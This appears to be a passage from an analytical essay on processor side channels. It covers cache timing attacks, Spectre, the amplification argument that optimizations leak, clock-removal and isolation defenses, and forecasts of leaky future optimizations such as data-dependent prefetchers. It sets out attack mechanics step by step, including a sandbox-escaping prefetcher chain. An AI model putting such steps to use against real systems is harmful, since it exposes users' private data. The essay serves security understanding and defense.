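# Do Performance Optimizations Guarantee an Endless Supply of Processor Side Channels?

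## Hidden processor state, timing leaks, and the question at issue

A processor side channel is an unintended way for one program to learn about another program's data from the behavior of hardware they share. The most common kind relies on timing. Processors run fast partly because they keep records of recent activity, which make some operations quicker than others. A program that times its own operations can therefore sometimes work out what another program has just done. Timing attacks on cryptographic software date from 1996. Interest grew sharply in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that read memory the operating system or the program itself should have protected. Side channels matter well beyond cryptography because phones, browsers and cloud servers all run code from strangers on the same chip as private data.

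People disagree about whether such channels will ever run out. Some hold that every performance optimization creates a leak. Others reply that any given chip has a finite number of parts that programs can share, and that engineers can divide or reset each one. Both positions depend on what a processor hides from the programs it runs, and why.

### The documented machine and the real one

Programmers write for an instruction set architecture (ISA), the documented behavior that a processor's maker promises to software. The ISA lists the instructions and the registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. Most PCs and servers use the x86 ISA, most phones use Arm, and RISC-V is a newer open standard. The microarchitecture is the way a particular chip implements its ISA. Two chips with very different microarchitectures can run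 the same x86 program and produce identical answers. The ISA does not specify whether a chip works on one instruction at a time or on hundreds, or how long anything takes. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that these omissions are deliberate, since they let old programs run on new chips and leave manufacturers free to optimize.

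A chip can be in many different conditions that the ISA treats as one. The registers and memory hold the same values in each, but a piece of data may be close to the processor in one and far away in another. This extra information, which the chip keeps but the ISA does not expose, is called microarchitectural state. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), by a group at Google who worked on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, describes every processor as a complicated machine that simulates the simple machine in the manual. Many states of the complicated machine correspond to a single state of the simple one. A program cannot distinguish those states by its results alone, but it often can if it has a clock.

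Much of the hidden state exists because memory is slow. Gruss (2020), in *Transient-Execution Attacks and Defenses*, compares an Intel chip from 2006 with one from 2019. The time for a multiplication fell from about 3 nanoseconds to 0.6, while a read from main memory took more than 50 nanoseconds on both. At the newer chip's speed of 5 GHz, 50 nanoseconds is 250 clock cycles. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that shortens this wait by keeping copies of recently used data, since a program is likely to need the same data or its neighbors again soon. It holds data in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes long. Chips have several levels of cache. On many Intel processors, each core (an independent processing unit) has two private caches, L1 and L2, and all the cores share a larger third. According to Mcilroy and colleagues, a read that finds its data in L1 takes about 3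 cycles on the fastest chips, and one that has to go on to L2 takes 12 or more.

Branches cause a different delay. A branch is a point where a program chooses between paths, for example by checking whether a number is below a limit. When the number has to come from main memory, the processor may not know which path is right for hundreds of cycles. A branch predictor records which way recent branches went and where they led, and uses that record to predict the path. In speculative execution, or speculation, the processor saves a checkpoint of its registers and starts running instructions along the predicted path. If the prediction was right, useful work is already done. If it was wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and discards the results, having lost little compared with sitting idle. A prefetcher similarly predicts which data a program will need. It tracks the addresses the program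 reads, and when they form a pattern, such as steady steps through a long list, it copies the next few lines into the cache ahead of time.

All of this hardware speeds up later execution by recording earlier activity, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) observed in *Spectre Attacks*. The record can therefore be read back. Buckley and colleagues point out that such hardware exists to improve average speed, so its contents must affect how fast programs run.

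### Learning a secret from one slow read

Suppose that a victim program holds a secret bit and reads one of two cache lines depending on its value: line A if the bit is 0, line B if it is 1. Both lines belong to a shared library, meaning code and constants that the operating system stores once and lets many programs read. Nothing in the lines themselves is secret, and an observer may read them too. Let a read take 40 cycles when the line is in the cache and 250 when it has to come from main memory. (These are round numbers for illustration, though of a realistic size.)

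The observer first makes sure that neither line is in the cache. The victim then runs and reads one of them, which brings that line in. Finally, the observer times a read of A and a read of B.

| Victim's secret bit | Line the victim reads | Observer's read of A | Observer's read of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 40 cycles | 250 cycles |
| 1 | B | 250 cycles | 40 cycles |

One timed read is enough to reveal the bit, and the other serves as a check. The observer never read the victim's private memory, and every instruction on both sides behaved as the ISA specifies. The bit leaked because the victim used it to choose which address to read.

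An observer can also detect a victim's memory accesses without sharing any cache lines with it. Data from any given address can go in only a few places in the cache, so the observer can fill those places with its own data, wait for the victim to run, and then time reads of that same data. If the victim used the line in question, it pushed out some of the observer's data, so one of the reads will be slow, whereas with shared lines a fast read reveals the access. Researchers call this method prime-and-probe, and according to Buckley and colleagues, the same basic approach works on branch predictors and prefetchers.

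Real measurements are noisier than those in the table. Other programs also move lines in and out of the cache, so, as Gruss stresses, the observer gets a probability rather than a certainty and usually has to repeat the measurement. The damage depends on what the victim's memory accesses reveal. *System Security 2* (2022), a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, shows two cases. One is a cache trace of a program decrypting with RSA, a common encryption method. The program does an extra multiplication for every 1 in its secret key, so the key's bits are plainly visible in the trace. The other is a trace of when a user presses keys. It does not reveal which keys, but machine learning can recover text from the intervals between presses.

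Some timing leaks don't depend on hidden state. The same slides include a program that checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The check takes slightly longer with each additional correct digit, so an attacker who times it needs at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. The programmer can fix this by always comparing all four digits. Physical leaks, such as those through power draw or sound, are also separate, and they generally require the attacker to be near the machine. The dispute about endless side channels concerns those that come from hardware state shared between programs.

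### Who leaks to whom

A security domain is a program, a virtual machine or a group of them whose data must not reach others without permission. Two customers renting virtual machines on the same cloud server are in different domains, and two websites open in the same browser should be too. A timing channel carries information from one domain to another through how long operations take.

Security researchers classify these channels by whether the sender cooperates, and *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definitions. In a covert channel, the sender leaks on purpose. For example, an app that is allowed to read a user's contacts but not to use the network could signal them to an accomplice app by touching some cache lines and leaving others alone. In a side channel, the victim leaks just by running normally, as in the example of lines A and B. Covert channels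 generally carry more data because the sender can choose what to touch and when, whereas a side-channel attacker has to synchronize with an uncooperative victim and filter out noise. People traditionally worried less about covert channels because they need an insider, but they are the case for defenders to aim at, because if even a willing sender cannot get a signal across, an unwitting one cannot either.

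Domains can share hardware by taking turns or by using it at the same time. They take turns when an operating system runs one domain on a core for a few milliseconds and then switches to another. The L1 cache and the branch predictor still hold traces of the earlier domain when the later one starts. Programs on different cores share the large last-level cache and the route to main memory simultaneously. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) runs two or more threads on one core at once, and these threads share much more hardware. On recent Intel chips, Gruss notes, the two threads share the L1 cache and the branch predictor, among other things. Wiping a resource between users only works if one user finishes before the next begins, so a resource in simultaneous use has to be divided instead.

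### Transient execution and Spectre

When a processor discards work done on a wrong guess, it restores its registers but leaves the cache as it is. Transient execution is the running of instructions that the processor later discards in this way, but whose traces remain in microarchitectural state. Kocher and colleagues' Spectre attack exploits it. Suppose a victim program receives a number from outside, checks that it is within the length of a list, reads that entry, and uses the entry's value to choose where to read in a second table. The attacker supplies valid numbers until the branch predictor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one far out of range when the list's length is not in the cache. While the processor waits for the length to arrive from main memory, it follows the prediction, reads a byte outside the list, which can be any secret in the victim's memory, and uses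 that byte to select one of 256 places in the second table. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the work, but the selected line of the second table stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 places, and the fast one reveals the secret byte.

"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" reports an unoptimized demonstration that read about 10 kilobytes per second on a laptop, and it confirms the weakness on Intel, AMD and Arm chips. On the laptop, the leak still worked with as many as 188 simple instructions between the check and the forbidden read. The paper also describes a JavaScript program that read private memory from the browser process running it.

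Mcilroy and colleagues explain why Spectre was a much more serious threat than earlier timing attacks. Those attacks could observe only computations that a program actually performed, so programmers could protect a secret by rewriting the few routines that handled it. A Spectre attacker triggers computations that the program should never have performed, and so can reach data that is merely stored in memory. The cache is only one way to get that data out. Kocher and colleagues list others that they had not built, such as competition for the circuit that does multiplications, and conclude that almost any observable effect of a speculative instruction could be used.

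The weakness also depends on the microarchitecture rather than the instruction set, and chips built to the newer RISC-V standard share it with x86 and Arm chips. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers in Germany and Belgium found that out-of-order RISC-V processors from SiFive and T-Head are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. The researchers leaked Linux kernel memory from one of these processors at 338 bytes per second.

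### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The question of whether processor side channels will ever run out involves three different claims, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The leakage claim is that any optimization whose timing depends on state shared between domains leaks, unless something separates the domains. A recent AMD case has these elements. To speed up cache lookups, AMD's processors compute a short hash of each address and use it to predict where in the cache the data sits. Different addresses can have the same hash. In the *SKYFALL* attack, disclosed in 2026, privileged software on the host machine exploits such collisions to recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the cache, though even the host's operator should not be able to read that machine's data.

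Mcilroy and colleagues defend a very broad version of the leakage claim, arguing formally that a program with a clock can observe nearly any optimization. Even if they are right, their argument leaves open whether two domains need to share the optimized state at all. Loose discussions of side channels often move from the claim that every optimization leaks by default to the much stronger claim that every optimization leaks whatever you do.

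The one-chip claim is that any given chip has a finite set of shared resources, so its channels can all be closed. The set is finite because a chip has a finite number of transistors, but the conclusion also requires that each resource can be divided or reset and that somebody has a complete list of them. If both conditions hold, the claim is strong, because defenders need to address each resource rather than each attack. There may be hundreds of ways to exploit a shared cache, some not yet discovered, and giving each domain its own part of the cache would defeat them all. Ge and colleagues designed time protection, their proposal for operating systems, on this principle.

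The successive-chips claim is that each new generation adds optimizations, so new channels keep appearing. No proof about a single chip could refute it, because it concerns an industry over decades. Its supporters can point to a steady supply of attacks. In September 2026, for example, Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* on Branch Target Reuse, an attack found by the research group VUSec that targets the just-in-time compilers in browsers (the components that turn a web page's code into machine instructions as it runs). But a new attack may exploit a predictor that everyone already knew was shared and nobody had fully separated, in which case it is evidence about patching more than about new hardware. Testing the successive-chips claim would require counting newly added shared state, which is harder than counting papers.

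The one-chip claim and the successive-chips claim can both be true. Write *R*(*c*) for the set of shared resources on chip *c*. The one-chip claim is that each *R*(*c*) is finite and every member can be separated. The successive-chips claim is that the union *R*(*c*₁) ∪ *R*(*c*₂) ∪ … keeps growing as companies make new chips. Suppose today's chip has 20 shared resources and its operating system separates all of them. Next year's model adds three more, one of which has no reset. Its 23 resources are still a finite set, and the single gap can be closed, perhaps by the time a third model adds two more resources.

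The example also shows an ambiguity in "new channels keep appearing". It could mean that new shared state keeps appearing, or that new openings do. A manufacturer that shipped every new predictor together with a way to divide or reset it would make the former true and the latter false. I suspect

 that much of the real disagreement is over whether manufacturers will do this, and whether anyone would notice if they missed a part.

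Software security has had a similar debate. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse enough that fixing them uses them up, or so dense that fixing them makes no difference. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) gave a third answer, that a heavily studied product such as Chrome can be cleaned up, but the world writes new code faster than anyone can clean it. Its two points correspond to the one-chip claim and the successive-chips claim. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) disputes the first point, concluding that any modern deployed software always has more flaws to find. The parallel with hardware is also imperfect, because a software flaw is a mistake, whereas a cache that answers quickly is working as intended. The TU Graz slides conclude from this that nobody can simply fix Spectre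 the way one fixes a bug.

### Why it matters for a very capable attacker

Side channels often come up in arguments about whether a computer could be secured against an attacker far more capable than any human, such as a future AI system. Defenders could in principle find every opening first if the number is bounded, but if it is endless, a cleverer attacker will always find another. Mozilla's April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" in its own software, the Firefox browser. It reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, none of them beyond an elite human researcher. A footnote qualifies the conclusion, since AI-written code could grow past what people can understand, and the complexity of its bugs could then grow as fast as the ability to find them.

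For processors, much depends on which chip the attacker faces and what the defenders know about it. If the chip is fixed and the defenders have identified and separated all its shared resources, greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker use this kind of channel, because no signal crosses. The attacker would need another route, such as a flaw in the separating software or a physical leak. An attacker who can wait for the next purchase of hardware is better off if new models arrive with shared state that nobody has yet separated. If today's chip has a finite number of shared resources but the defenders haven't found them all, skill matters a great deal, because a more capable attacker may find the rest first.

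## The argument that every optimization creates a leak

People who think optimization always leaks can cite a mathematical argument that Mcilroy and colleagues published in 2019, after about a year of trying to protect Chrome's JavaScript engine from Spectre. The argument uses caches and branch predictors only as examples, and it applies to any complicated machine that imitates a simpler one while a program reads a clock.

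### One documented state, many hidden ones

Mcilroy and colleagues define an architecture as a rule that takes a program and a state σ, the contents of the documented machine's registers and memory, and produces the next state. A real chip is also such a rule, but its states, written μ, are more detailed and include the caches, the predictors and everything else. A function *R* maps each detailed state μ to the documented state *R*(μ) that it represents, and every σ must have at least one μ. If two detailed states differ only in whether some line X is in the cache, *R* maps both to the same σ.

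The chip implements its architecture correctly if, whenever the documented machine goes from state σ to state σ′, the chip goes from a hidden state that represents σ to one that represents σ′. This definition does not limit how many steps the chip takes, so engineers can add any hidden state and use it to make the chip finish sooner.

A program can store information in that extra state. Suppose it receives a bit, reads line X if the bit is 1 and line Y if the bit is 0, and then clears its registers. On the documented machine, both runs end in the same state, φ, which doesn't contain the bit. On the chip, they end in two different hidden states, both of which *R* maps to φ, and anyone who could inspect the cache would know the bit. Mcilroy and colleagues use the term "optimization trigger" for code that leaves such a difference behind, if the difference will make later code run faster or slower.

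To recover the bit, the program needs a second piece of code, called an optimization opportunity, whose speed depends on the hidden state. Here, that code is a timed read of X, as in the earlier example of lines A and B.

Their clock can be very poor. After the chip has taken *n* steps, the clock shows *C*(*n*). This reading starts at zero and never decreases, and for some average rate *r* > 0 and bound *B*, |*C*(*n*) − *rn*| ≤ *B* for every *n*. The reading may therefore be wrong at any moment, but never by more than a fixed amount. The definition allows a clock that ticks once a second but excludes one that stops for good or drifts without limit.

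### A clock too slow to see one cache miss

Mcilroy and colleagues give the example of a read from L1, which is 9 cycles faster than one that has to go on to L2. At 3 GHz, that difference is 3 nanoseconds, while the clocks that programming languages offer typically advance every 1,000 nanoseconds. They prove an "amplification lemma" to show that such a clock is still enough to detect the difference.

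Suppose a cache holds a single line, and a hit takes 3 cycles and a miss 12. In each round, the program reads line X if its secret bit is 1 or line Y if it is 0 (the trigger), then reads X (the opportunity). The cache starts with neither X nor Y, and the clock has just ticked. If the bit is 1, the first read of X is slow and every later one is fast, because nothing evicts X. If the bit is 0, X and Y keep evicting each other, so every read is slow.

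| Rounds | Time if the bit is 1 | Time if the bit is 0 | Clock ticks if 1 | Clock ticks if 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ns | 8 ns | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 203 ns | 800 ns | 0 | 0 |
| 334 | 671 ns | 2,672 ns | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2,003 ns | 8,000 ns | 2 | 8 |

The figure of 334 comes from the lemma. Let δ be the gap, in steps, between the opportunity's fast and slow runs. The program repeats the trigger and opportunity max(*B*, *B*/*r*)/δ times, rounded up, and then reads the clock once. *B* is one tick, *r* is 1/3,000 of a tick per cycle, and δ is 9, so the count is 3,000/9, which rounds up to 334. If the clock can err in both directions, the program needs about twice as many rounds, because the clock may be ahead during the fast run and behind during the slow one.

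The formula also omits the trigger's time, although the clock keeps running during the trigger. In the example this helps the attacker, because the trigger is slow for a 0 as well, but it can also hurt. Suppose that something empties the cache before every round, and that for a 0 the trigger reads nothing. A 1 then takes a slow read and a fast one, 15 cycles, while a 0 takes one slow read, 12 cycles. The gap has shrunk from 9 cycles to 3 and changed direction. Xiao and Ainsworth (2022), in *Hacky Racers*, warn that plain repetition can cancel its own signal in this way. Repetition also needs a secret that the attacker can make the victim use repeatedly.

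Both problems disappear if the attacker can stretch the trace of a single use. Röttger and Janc (2021), of Google's security team, did this in Chrome by exploiting the rule many caches use to choose which line to evict. With the right pattern of reads, one extra line in the cache causes a long run of misses, whereas without it the reads keep hitting. They read the secret once and let the delay build up afterwards. Their demonstration leaked 1 kilobyte per second in Chrome on an Intel chip, and another version leaked 60 bytes per second with a clock no finer than a millisecond. *Optimization and Amplification of Cache Side Channel Signals* (2023) reports recovering a cache signal with a timer coarser than 100 milliseconds.

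The lemma concerns one given trigger and opportunity. Mcilroy and colleagues extend it to optimizations in general with a less formal argument. Engineers build an optimization to make programs some percentage faster however long they run, so it has to keep working when a program triggers it repeatedly. If it shut off after a while, it would save only a fixed number of seconds, which would be a negligible share of a long run. A chip also couldn't hide the savings by making the program wait, because the wait would cancel them. They conclude that coarser timers reduce the rate of a leak without preventing it. They first present this, accurately, as an argument about "nearly all" optimizations, but a few paragraphs later they refer to it as a proof about any optimization.

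### The argument as four premises

Stripped of notation, the case looks like this:

1. Speeding up the average case makes running time vary from one case to another.
2. The variation depends on hidden state that earlier activity left behind.
3. Another party can influence or observe that state.
4. That party can measure the difference.

If all four hold for every optimization, every optimization leaks. To prevent a leak in a given piece of hardware, a defender needs to make only one of them false.

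Some optimizations speed up every case equally, without making timing more variable. A circuit that multiplies any two numbers in three cycles instead of five is faster and reveals no more about the numbers. But such optimizations account for little of the speed of modern chips. Engineers have not been able to make every read from main memory quick, so they make the likely ones quick, and a wrong guess takes longer. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that even the uniform multiplier can leak information if two threads on one core compete for it.

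Variation doesn't always come from hidden state, so the premise is false as a universal statement. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) notes that on some processors the time for a multiplication depends on the numbers being multiplied. A program that multiplies by a secret then leaks through its running time, even if it leaves nothing behind in a cache. Defenders can't stop this leak by dividing or wiping the shared hardware. The same paper concludes that hardware alone cannot provide side-channel security. For instance, the PIN check that stops at the first wrong digit leaks on any chip.

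Programmers can protect their own secrets by writing what cryptographers call constant-time code, in which a secret never determines which way a branch goes or which address the program reads, and is never an input to an instruction whose running time varies. The caches and predictors still hold traces of the program that an observer can read, but those traces reveal only public behavior. Every optimization stays on, and none leaks the secret. I think this is the best counterexample to the claim that every optimization leaks, because it requires no change to the chip.

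The weakness of the constant-time rule is that the chip determines which instructions vary in duration. Suppose a new processor skips a write when memory already holds the value, an optimization called silent stores. The time for a write then depends on the data, and code that was safe on an older chip may not be safe on the new one. Data memory-dependent prefetchers, which treat values in memory as addresses worth fetching, undermine the rule in much the same way. *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures* (2024) describes models of the leaks from eight classes of optimization, including silent stores. Combining these with different kinds of prediction gives 108 models for testing widely used cryptographic code, with the traditional constant-time rule as the baseline.

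Speculation can also undermine constant-time programming, because a processor that mispredicts may run a program's instructions in an order the programmer never intended. *ProSpeCT* (2023) proposes a form of speculation that is provably secure for constant-time code. Most software would not benefit, because large programs such as web browsers aren't written entirely in constant-time code.

### A domain without a clock

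If the attacker has no clock, the fourth premise fails. Cloudflare, which runs customers' JavaScript on its servers, came close to arranging this. Its Workers service puts thousands of customers in a single process, so a Spectre attack by one could reach the others' data. To prevent that, Cloudflare froze the clock while a customer's code was computing and let it advance only when the code communicated with something outside. It also banned threads and shared memory, because one thread can serve as a clock by counting while another reads the total. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reports that none of the known techniques for building a timer worked inside the service, which made a purely local attack impossible.

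But a customer's program can still send messages to a computer elsewhere, and that computer has a clock. The 2021 group used one to leak 120 bits per hour. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with better amplification. Even a timing server about 1,200 kilometers away could, in the median, distinguish delays of a few hundred microseconds. Individual readings could be off by milliseconds, and a single read's delay could be amplified to only about 0.4 milliseconds before routine interrupts disturbed the cache, so they repeated the amplified measurement until the total delay exceeded the noise. On Cloudflare's live service, attacking only their own accounts, they leaked up to 12 bits per second at 99.16 percent accuracy. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds to leak, compared with more than two hours at the 2021 rate.

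This is nearly a direct test of the amplification lemma outside its idealized setting, and the lemma held up well. The model is deterministic and the real service is noisy, but the noise averaged out. *Analysis of Root Causes and Defense Strategies for Attacks on Microarchitectural Optimizations* (Holtryd, Manivannan and Stenström, 2022) lists determinism as one of four root causes of timing attacks, alongside sharing, access violation and information flow. Adding randomness to a clock targets determinism, and the obvious way for an attacker to counter it is to repeat the measurement.

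Removing timing features one at a time does not work well either. Xiao and Ainsworth built a timer that exploits the processor's ability to run independent instructions in parallel. They raced two sequences of instructions so that the winner determined what was left in the cache, then amplified the result until a coarse clock could read it. The method needs only arithmetic, branches, memory reads and a coarse clock, none of which a browser can remove. In *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, concede that even listing all the clocks available to a web page is difficult.

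A domain with no clock is still possible, but it must be unable to choose when it signals to anyone who has one. A sealed job that computes overnight and releases its results at exactly 6 a.m. would qualify, and for that job the premise is false. A web page under the same restriction would be of little use.

Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that Cloudflare began protecting each customer's memory with hardware keys in September 2025. The processor refuses any read made under the wrong key. They say this reduces the risk of Spectre attacks but does not eliminate it, partly because the hardware supports only a limited number of keys.

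### What the model proves about sharing

In the amplification lemma, a single program holds the bit, runs the trigger and the opportunity, and reads the clock. The model has one hidden state μ and no security domains. The lemma proves that a channel exists wherever the code that knows the secret and the code that can read the clock share hidden state that affects timing, but it does not prove that two domains must share such state.

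The same notation can describe a chip whose optimizations don't leak. Let μ be a pair (μ_A, μ_B). Domain A's instructions change only μ_A, and their speed depends only on μ_A; the same goes for domain B and μ_B. Each domain has its own portion of cache and its own predictor entries, and both run faster for having them. The chip still satisfies the definition of correctness, since *R* can ignore how the hidden state is organized. When A runs a trigger, μ_B is the same afterwards whichever bit A holds, so B's opportunity takes the same time. The gap δ is therefore zero, and so is its sum over any number of rounds. The only other condition is that the start time of B's turn must not depend on what A did, or B could learn something from that alone.

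Mcilroy and colleagues suggest that constant-time implementations, which use no optimizations, may be the only way to avoid timing leaks. This follows for code that shares everything, but not in general. They had good reason to focus on such code, because Chrome at the time could run JavaScript from several websites in one process.

They also mention a case that suggests the opposite. Intel's processors predict where indirect jumps will lead using a table called the branch target buffer. Two threads on the same core used to share this table, so one process could plant predictions that another would follow. Intel then released a microcode update, a change to the chip's internal control code, that stopped the threads from sharing it. Ge and colleagues propose time protection, which is meant to do the same for every shared resource. The mathematics can't establish whether engineers can split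 all of μ this way, because that depends on the particular chip. Even listing the hidden state is difficult because manufacturers keep their designs secret, and Mcilroy and colleagues put this difficulty first among their open problems.

### The universal read gadget and Chrome's move to separate processes

Their conclusions were bleak for code within a single process, which shares both hardware state and memory addresses. They define a universal read gadget as a procedure that takes any memory address in the process and a bit position, and returns that bit through a side channel. They found that on most processors of the time, an attacker could write one in most programming languages that have a timer. The key step is to make the processor treat a number the attacker chose as a memory address while it is following a wrong guess.

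Ordinary language features make this possible. Bounds checks on lists are the simplest case. Another is code that handles objects of several types. After many objects of one type, the processor predicts that the next will be the same type, and if it is wrong, it may briefly read an integer as an address. Mcilroy and colleagues list eight such features, including switch statements. Their gadgets leaked more than a kilobyte per second in C++ with 99.99 percent accuracy, and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a low-resolution timer.

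A safe language checks every memory access, and for decades programmers had assumed that these checks could keep two pieces of code apart within one process. But a processor that guesses the outcome of a check runs past it. The group first tried to fix this in software by inserting a barrier instruction at every branch, which made a standard JavaScript benchmark run 2.8 times slower. A faster method forces an address to a harmless value whenever the processor has guessed wrong, and its most general form slowed execution by 19 percent. At one point an engineer unwittingly deleted some of these protections by adding an unrelated improvement to the compiler. The group found no practical software defense against Spectre variant 4, in which the processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write and reads stale data.

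Chrome shipped several of these repairs in 2018, along with a coarser clock. Kiriansky and Waldspurger (2018), in *Speculative Buffer Overflows*, report a resolution of 100 microseconds and observe that this only slowed attacks down. Google then adopted Site Isolation, a design in which each process that displays web pages handles pages from only one site, and the browser withholds other sites' sensitive data from it. Chromium's engineers now assume that any active code can read everything in its own address space, so they aim to keep other people's secrets out of it. Google (2018) turned the feature on for 99 percent of desktop users with Chrome 67 and announced that it planned to bring precise timers back. Xiao and Ainsworth put the restored resolution at 5 microseconds, and the change suggests that Google no longer relied on coarse clocks.

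Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes full site isolation on desktop computers and partial isolation on Android, where Chrome gives separate processes mainly to sites that users log in to. Chrome does not isolate sites on iPhones or on Android devices with less than 2 gigabytes of memory. A "site" includes every address under the same registered domain, so a neglected subdomain that an intruder has taken over can share a process with the main site.

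Site Isolation leaves the caches and predictors shared between processes. It moves the secrets out of the gadget's reach, which protects them only if the boundary between processes holds. Chromium's threat model excludes attacks across that boundary, on the grounds that the hardware, the microcode and the operating system have to enforce it and a browser can do nothing if they fail. Mcilroy and colleagues argued that nearly every optimization is observable, but they ended up relying on hardware makers and operating-system developers to keep two processes apart.

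## New optimizations and the new data they expose

The argument from hidden state explains why an optimization leaks to code that shares it, but we can't use it to predict what the next chip will add. The claim about successive chips is a forecast, and Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues made the most careful version of it in *Opening Pandora's Box* (2021). They searched the computer architecture literature for optimizations that designers had proposed but mostly not yet sold, and worked out what each would leak if a manufacturer built it. They reasoned that designers take ideas from published work and will need more of those ideas, because transistors no longer shrink as fast as they used to and more of the speed of new chips has to come from shortcuts and guesses.

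They kept only the optimizations that would leak data earlier attacks could not reach, or that would leak data through a mechanism nobody had studied. This left seven classes.

| Class | What the hardware does | Newly exposed data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation simplification | Shortens an operation when an input makes it easy, such as multiplying by zero | Inputs to arithmetic |
| Pipeline compression | Packs small numbers together as they move through the processor | Inputs to arithmetic, register contents |
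| Silent stores | Skips a write when memory already holds the value | Data being written, memory contents |
| Computation reuse | Looks up the result of an earlier identical calculation | Inputs to arithmetic |
| Value prediction | Guesses an instruction's result before it arrives | Results of arithmetic, data read from memory |
| Register-file compression | Lets registers with matching or very small values share space | Results of arithmetic, register contents |
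| Data memory-dependent prefetching | Uses values in memory to choose what to fetch next | Memory contents |

The group picked these classes for their danger, so the list is weak evidence of how often a new optimization exposes anything new. The same paper describes some optimizations that mostly don't. For example, a processor could simplify a program's most frequently used code as it runs, such as by working out constant expressions once. This would usually reveal only which path the program took, which chips already leak. The list may also be incomplete, since manufacturers don't publish everything they build.

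### Transmitters and leakage descriptors

A transmitter is an instruction or mechanism whose use of hardware depends on data in a way that lets an observer infer something about that data. A memory read is a transmitter for its address, because the address determines which cache line changes, but on most chips it is not a transmitter for the value it returns. Constant-time programming avoids passing secrets to transmitters, while a Spectre attack makes the processor pass a secret to a transmitter when the program itself never would.

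Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues specify each leak with a function they call a microarchitectural leakage descriptor. Its inputs can be instructions in progress, hidden state such as cache contents, and the values in registers or memory. It assigns a different number to each outcome an observer could tell apart. If there are *S* such outcomes, the observer learns at most log₂ *S* bits at a time.

An adder that always takes one cycle has a single outcome, so it leaks nothing. A multiplier that skips its work when either input is zero has two outcomes, so it leaks at most one bit. For a program that shares no memory with the observer, a cache with 64 sets (groups of places where a given line can go) has 65 outcomes (a hit, or a miss in any one of the sets), which is slightly more than 6 bits. These are upper limits, and the actual leak depends on who controls the inputs. If one of the multiplier's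 inputs is secret and the other is a public zero, the observer learns nothing about the secret, because the multiplier skips its work either way. An observer who can set the other input to 1 learns whether the secret is zero.

Small leaks like this add up if the attacker can repeat the experiment. Silent stores, computation reuse and value prediction all reveal whether one value equals another. An attacker who controls one of the two values can try every possibility for the other. Finding a 32-bit secret this way could take about 4.3 billion attempts, but it takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 if the attacker can compare one byte at a time.

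The paper's main table records which data leaks on an ordinary server processor of the time, and what each of the seven classes would add. It separates data in use, which an instruction takes in or produces, from data at rest, which sits in registers or memory whether or not any instruction touches it. The ordinary processor already leaked the addresses of reads and writes, the direction of branches, and the inputs to division and floating-point arithmetic. It did not leak the inputs to other integer arithmetic, the results of arithmetic, the data that reads and writes carry, or data at rest, as long as the program contained no code that a Spectre attack could use. With all seven classes added, every entry in the table becomes unsafe, including the inputs and results of every instruction and all data at rest.

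That result describes a hypothetical chip with all seven optimizations. "Unsafe" means only that some function of the data leaks under some conditions, to an idealized observer who can see which hardware is busy on every clock cycle. Still, constant-time code needs at least a few operations that are safe to use on secrets, and such a chip would have none unless the manufacturer provided a way to switch the optimizations off.

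### A prefetcher that reads the secret itself

The paper's most alarming case is the data memory-dependent prefetcher. Unlike an ordinary prefetcher, it bases its predictions on the values stored in memory as well as the addresses a program reads, because many programs use one value to find the next.

Some programs use each entry in a list Z as a position in a second list, Y, and the value there as a position in a third list, X. Programs that handle graphs or mostly empty tables do this constantly, and the positions are too irregular for an ordinary prefetcher to predict. A published prefetcher design, which Intel has patented, detects where the three lists begin and then follows the chain four entries ahead of the program.

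Suppose an attacker's code runs in a sandbox, where software checks every memory access to keep the code inside its own area.

1. The attacker's program follows the chain through its own lists. Every access passes its check, and the prefetcher learns the pattern.
2. As the program nears the end of Z, the prefetcher looks four entries ahead and reads past the end, because it doesn't know how long the list is. The attacker has left a number there.
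3. The prefetcher uses that number as a position in Y. The position is far outside the sandbox, and the prefetcher reads the secret stored there.
4. The prefetcher uses the secret as a position in X and copies the line at that position into the cache.
5. The attacker uses timing to find out which line arrived, and so learns about the secret.

The prefetcher reads the secret on its own, without any instruction reading it, not even one that the processor later discards. A barrier against Spectre makes the processor wait until a check is complete, which doesn't help here because the checks all finish correctly. The attacker can target other addresses by changing the number in step 2, which makes this a universal read gadget that works without speculative execution. The chain needs three lists. With only two, the prefetcher would use the value just past the end of Z to choose a cache line and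 stop there, so the attacker would learn only about the few entries after Z.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had no chip with this prefetcher. They confirmed that eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the Linux operating system, would accept a suitable program, and they compared the remaining steps with the published design.

### Apple's prefetcher and constant-time code

Apple had already shipped a different prefetcher of this class. *Augury* (Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues, 2022) reported finding it in Apple's processors and using it for the first attack on data at rest. The M1 chip, which contains the prefetcher, went on sale in 2020, before the forecast appeared, and Apple had received a patent for a similar prefetcher in February 2018.

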